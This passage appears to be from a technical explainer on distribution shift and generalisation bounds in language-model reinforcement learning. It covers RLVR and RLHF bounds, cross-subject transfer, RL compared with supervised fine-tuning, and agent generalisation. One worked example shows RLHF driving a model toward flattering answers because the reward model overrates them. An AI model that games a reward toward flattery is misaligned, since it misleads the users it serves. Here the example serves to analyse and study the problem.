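Zhu and colleagues' bound assumes no distribution shift. In an appendix, they extend it to other distributions, but the developer needs labelled prompts from the new distribution. The formula no longer includes the compressed size, because those prompts were not used in training. With 4,096 prompts and 64 answers to each, the penalty is only 2.4 points.

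This is an ordinary test of a frozen policy, and a developer could run the same test on held-out prompts from the training distribution. Holding out 4,096 mathematics problems, less than 1% of the total, would give a tighter guarantee than the 10.9 points above and would work for the more accurate teacher too. The compression bound is therefore useful mainly when a developer can't spare any prompts for testing, or for explaining why training generalises at all.

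The appendix reports tests of each student on the three domains it did not train on. In nine of the twelve combinations, the guarantee was higher than the original model's accuracy. Mathematics was the best domain to train on, with an improvement of 25.9 points on general knowledge. The worst result was a loss of 4.0 points on mathematics after training on SQL. Every student trained on another domain had a guarantee below 13% on SQL.

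The improvement of 25.9 points may not all come from better reasoning. Both the mathematics and the general-knowledge checkers require the final answer to be inside a box, in a particular notation. A model that learns to box its answers in mathematics would score higher on general knowledge even without any new knowledge.

### Rewards learned from people

In RLHF, the reward itself can differ between training and use. The reward model learns from earlier models' answers, then scores answers from a model that keeps changing. Tang, Chen and He (2026) give the resulting error its own term in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*.

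Let r\* be the reward that people would really give an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, and r̂ the reward model's prediction. Developers usually also charge the model for moving away from a fixed *reference model*, such as the model before RLHF. The charge for answer y to prompt x is β times the log ratio

$$\ell(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The average of ℓ over the model's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model. A few rare answers can have extreme ratios, so developers often clip ℓ to the range from −τ to τ.

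The measured score uses r̂ and the clipped charge, and it averages over n prompts with K answers to each. The target score uses r\* and the exact charge, over all prompts and answers. Tang and colleagues insert two middle terms between these scores and take absolute values. For a fixed policy, with probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is at most

$$\underbrace{(1+2\beta\tau)\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(4/\delta)}{2nK}}\right)}_{\text{sampling}}+\underbrace{\mathcal{C}\,\sqrt{L}}_{\text{reward shift}}+\underbrace{\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(|\ell|-\tau,\,0)\right]}_{\text{KL clipping}}$$

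The sampling term has one part for prompts and one for answers, as in the RLVR bound. With 1,000 prompts, four answers to each, β = 0.05, τ = 5 and δ = 0.05, the sampling term is about 0.11.

In the reward shift term, L is the reward model's mean squared error on the kind of answers it trained on. The coverage coefficient 𝒞 measures how far the new policy's prompts and answers differ from the reward model's training data. It is the square root of the average squared probability ratio between the two distributions, and equals 1 if they match.

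Suppose the reward model overrates flattering answers by 0.35 and scores all others correctly. Flattering answers make up 2% of its training data, so its root-mean-square error √L on that data is only 0.05. RLHF then raises their share to 50%, because they earn high predicted rewards. The coverage coefficient is then 3.6 and the bound on the error is 0.177. The actual error is 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175, so the bound is nearly exact. Scoring more prompts with the same reward model would not reduce this error.

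The bound is much looser if the policy changes a little at every token, because the probability ratios multiply. If the average squared ratio is 1.04 per token, as in the earlier example of a 50–50 choice that becomes 60–40, then 𝒞 is about 50 for an answer of 200 tokens. Even for a reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.05, the bound is then 2.5, although the largest possible error is 1. Developers can't calculate L directly either, since preference labels show which of two answers people preferred but not the reward r\*.

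The KL clipping term is the average amount that clipping removes from the KL penalty. It is an error in the training objective, and more data can't reduce it. A developer who only wants to know how much people will like the answers can ignore it, because the penalty applies only during training.

The bound accounts for prompt shift only in the reward model, whose training prompts may differ from the n prompts used to score the policy. Tang and colleagues assume those n prompts come from the deployment distribution, so the bound needs another term if users ask about different subjects.

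### Dividing the budget

Raising the clipping threshold τ makes the sampling term larger and the clipping term smaller. Write α for the bracket that multiplies (1 + 2βτ). Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives

$$2\beta\alpha-\beta\,\Pr(|\ell|>\tau)=0$$

so the best threshold clips a share 2α of the answers. With 1,000 prompts and four answers to each, that is about 14%. With 100,000 prompts it is 1.4%, since less noise leaves less reason to distort the charge. The rule minimises a bound rather than the error itself, and Tang and colleagues call it a heuristic when the developer sets τ from the same answers that the bound is about.

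For a fixed total number of answers, the bound is smallest with one answer per prompt. Reading a long prompt takes computing time, though, and further answers can reuse that work. If reading the prompt costs c₁ and writing one answer costs c₂, the best number of answers per prompt is

$$K^{\star}=\max\left\{1,\;\left(\frac{c_1}{c_2}\right)^{2/3}\right\}$$

A prompt that takes eight times as many resources as an answer should get four answers, and a prompt that takes fewer resources than an answer should get one answer. A refinement allows more answers when answers to the same prompt vary a lot.

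This advice also applies to the RLVR guarantee. Zhu and colleagues generate their 262,144 answers per domain after training, when there is only one model to measure, so the ordinary concentration bound is enough for this part of the error. In mathematics, generating one answer to each of 262,144 random training prompts would reduce the combined answer and subsampling penalties from 3.2 points to about 0.3.

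The advice applies to measuring a policy, but training one may require more answers per prompt. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training language models, scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt, so it needs at least two answers to each prompt.

Tang and colleagues give no formula for the number of preference labels. More labels can reduce the reward model's error L, and labels on answers from the current policy can also reduce the coverage coefficient. In the flattery example, reward shift contributes 0.18 and sampling 0.11, so new labels on current answers would be more useful than more prompts.

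### Transfer to other subjects

Most evidence on shift in language models comes from experiments that train a model in one subject and measure how its accuracy changes in that subject and in others. If the training subject is the training distribution and another subject is the deployment distribution, the shift component is the model's accuracy in the first minus its accuracy in the second. For example, if training in mathematics adds 10 points in mathematics and 2 in law, the shift component increases by 8 points, even though the model has improved in both. This calculation is approximate because benchmark problems seldom come from exactly the same source as the training problems.

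*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and knowledge-heavy subjects such as law and medicine. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the subjects used for training and fell by 3.2 points in others. A few extreme models account for much of the gap between these changes, which averages 6.1 points but has a median of only 2.5. Eight of the 18 models got worse in the subjects they were trained on, which suggests that something besides transfer, perhaps the prompt format or the limit on answer length, affected the scores.

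Their controlled experiment is better evidence. They trained copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from mathematics, programming or knowledge-heavy subjects. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere, so the shift component grew by about 5 points. It grew by about the same amount with a different algorithm and with a different starting model. With the different starting model, though, accuracy outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points, so training in one subject does not always reduce accuracy in the others.

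Transfer was best between similar kinds of reasoning. Training on mathematics helped with programming, but training on either one didn't help with knowledge-heavy subjects. Training on knowledge-heavy problems improved accuracy in mathematics but reduced it in the knowledge-heavy subjects themselves, perhaps because questions about medicine, law and tables have little in common.

Hu and colleagues also found that the difference between gains inside and outside mathematics grew during training before levelling off. They describe this as overfitting, but the in-subject scores come from problems that the model did not train on. The growing difference is therefore a growing shift component and gives little information about the sampling component.

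Later studies disagree about which subjects transfer well. Zhu and colleagues found that mathematics was the best source of transfer, but *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) ranks it among the least transferable of six domains. That study's training schedule, which chooses domains partly by how much they help the others, raised average accuracy by 1.6 to 2.8 points over other schedules on two small models. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that training in other domains interferes more with mathematics and science than with puzzles and logic. The rankings probably depend on the starting model, the problems and the answer format, so none of them can be relied on for a new combination of these.

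*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) partly tests whether improvement comes from learning the answer format. It trains a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, then evaluates it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The original model solved 83% of these problems. It solved 82% after training on worked examples and 88% after reinforcement learning. The original model already formatted its answers correctly, so the improvement after reinforcement learning is unlikely to come from formatting.

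### Reinforcement learning and imitation

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to reproduce example answers. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared it with reinforcement learning on two tasks, using an 11-billion-parameter model that accepts text and images. In a card game, the model combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt states the rule each time. In a navigation task, the model gives compass directions in training but has to use "left" and "right" in the test. Other tests change the city or the colour of the cards.

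Both methods started from the same model and used the same amount of compute. The table gives success rates in the changed task, except in the rows for directions, which give the percentage of correct steps.

| What changed | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card values, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
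| Directions, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Directions, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Card colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| City | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them all. The failure of supervised fine-tuning resembles the earlier example in which the coin was always at the end of the level. When a jack counts as 10 in every training example, "a jack is 10" and "a jack is whatever the prompt says" fit the examples equally well. The same ambiguity exists in reinforcement learning, so its advantage must come from something other than the content of the training tasks. It may change the original model's habit of following instructions less than supervised fine-tuning does.

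The advantage depended on the starting model having had some supervised fine-tuning. Without it, reinforcement learning failed in every run because the model's answers were too disorganised to score. Reinforcement learning also could not repair a model that had been given too much supervised fine-tuning. The gains on changed card values depended on how often the model could revise its answer after feedback from a checker, ranging from 0.5 points with one check to 6.0 with ten.

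These results are compatible with those of Hu and colleagues because the two studies make different comparisons. Chu and colleagues compare reinforcement learning with imitation when one feature of a task changes, while Hu and colleagues compare reinforcement learning with no further training when the whole subject changes. Reinforcement learning can transfer better than imitation and still leave a model worse at law than it was before.

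The choice of training examples may explain part of the difference in generalisation between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) argues this for models that handle images, and filters the supervised fine-tuning data to narrow the gap. Nobody knows exactly what a model saw before reinforcement learning, so *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) uses artificial puzzles in which the model is given a short program and an output and must find an input that produces it. This lets researchers control how the test differs from training and observe which solution strategy the model learns.

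### Agents in unfamiliar environments

A language model can also act as an agent that takes many steps, for example by clicking through a website. The task is then the level, and the whole interaction is the episode. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents in one of five text-based environments and tested them in all five. The table gives the change in score, in points, for a seven-billion-parameter model.

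| Training environment | Change in that environment | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (questions with a search engine) | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting items in a game) | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | +21.8 | −3.2 |

The average gain was 41 points in the training environment and 3 points elsewhere, so the shift component grew by about 38 points. The 3-point average includes some large losses. For example, after training in BabyAI, the agent's score in WebShop fell from 28.6 to 10.3.

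Changes within an environment lowered scores much less. Training only on easy WebShop tasks raised the same model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, compared with 81.4 after training on the hard tasks. The agent evidently has to learn how an environment works, including which commands it accepts, and this knowledge helps with every task there but with few tasks elsewhere. Xi and colleagues also trained agents in several environments, mixed or one after another, and the agents performed well across them with little forgetting. This removes shift by adding environments to the training distribution, so it doesn't help with an environment nobody anticipated.

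In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) looked for training environments that preserve an agent's performance in unknown ones. They trained a model with eight billion parameters in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. In their early experiments, scores in the other environments fell as scores in the training environment rose. Performance in the other environments dropped least when training observations contained a lot of information and the tasks needed long plans. Realism mattered less than these two properties. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared agents better for a simulated science laboratory than training on ALFWorld, whose household tasks look much more like laboratory work.

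Four environments are too few to separate the effects of these two properties, but Liu and colleagues tested one property directly by adding small amounts of irrelevant text to the training observations without changing the tasks. Performance in other environments consistently improved. This form of domain randomisation takes almost no effort because it works with any existing text environment.

Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning protected the agent's performance in the environments that the examples covered, even when reinforcement learning then took place in a different environment, but it worsened performance in environments that the examples left out. Step-by-step reasoning before each action did not always raise the agent's score in the training environment, but without it the agent's performance fell more in other environments. A developer who compared the agent with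 and without reasoning only on held-out tasks from the training environment could easily decide to leave the reasoning out to save computing time.
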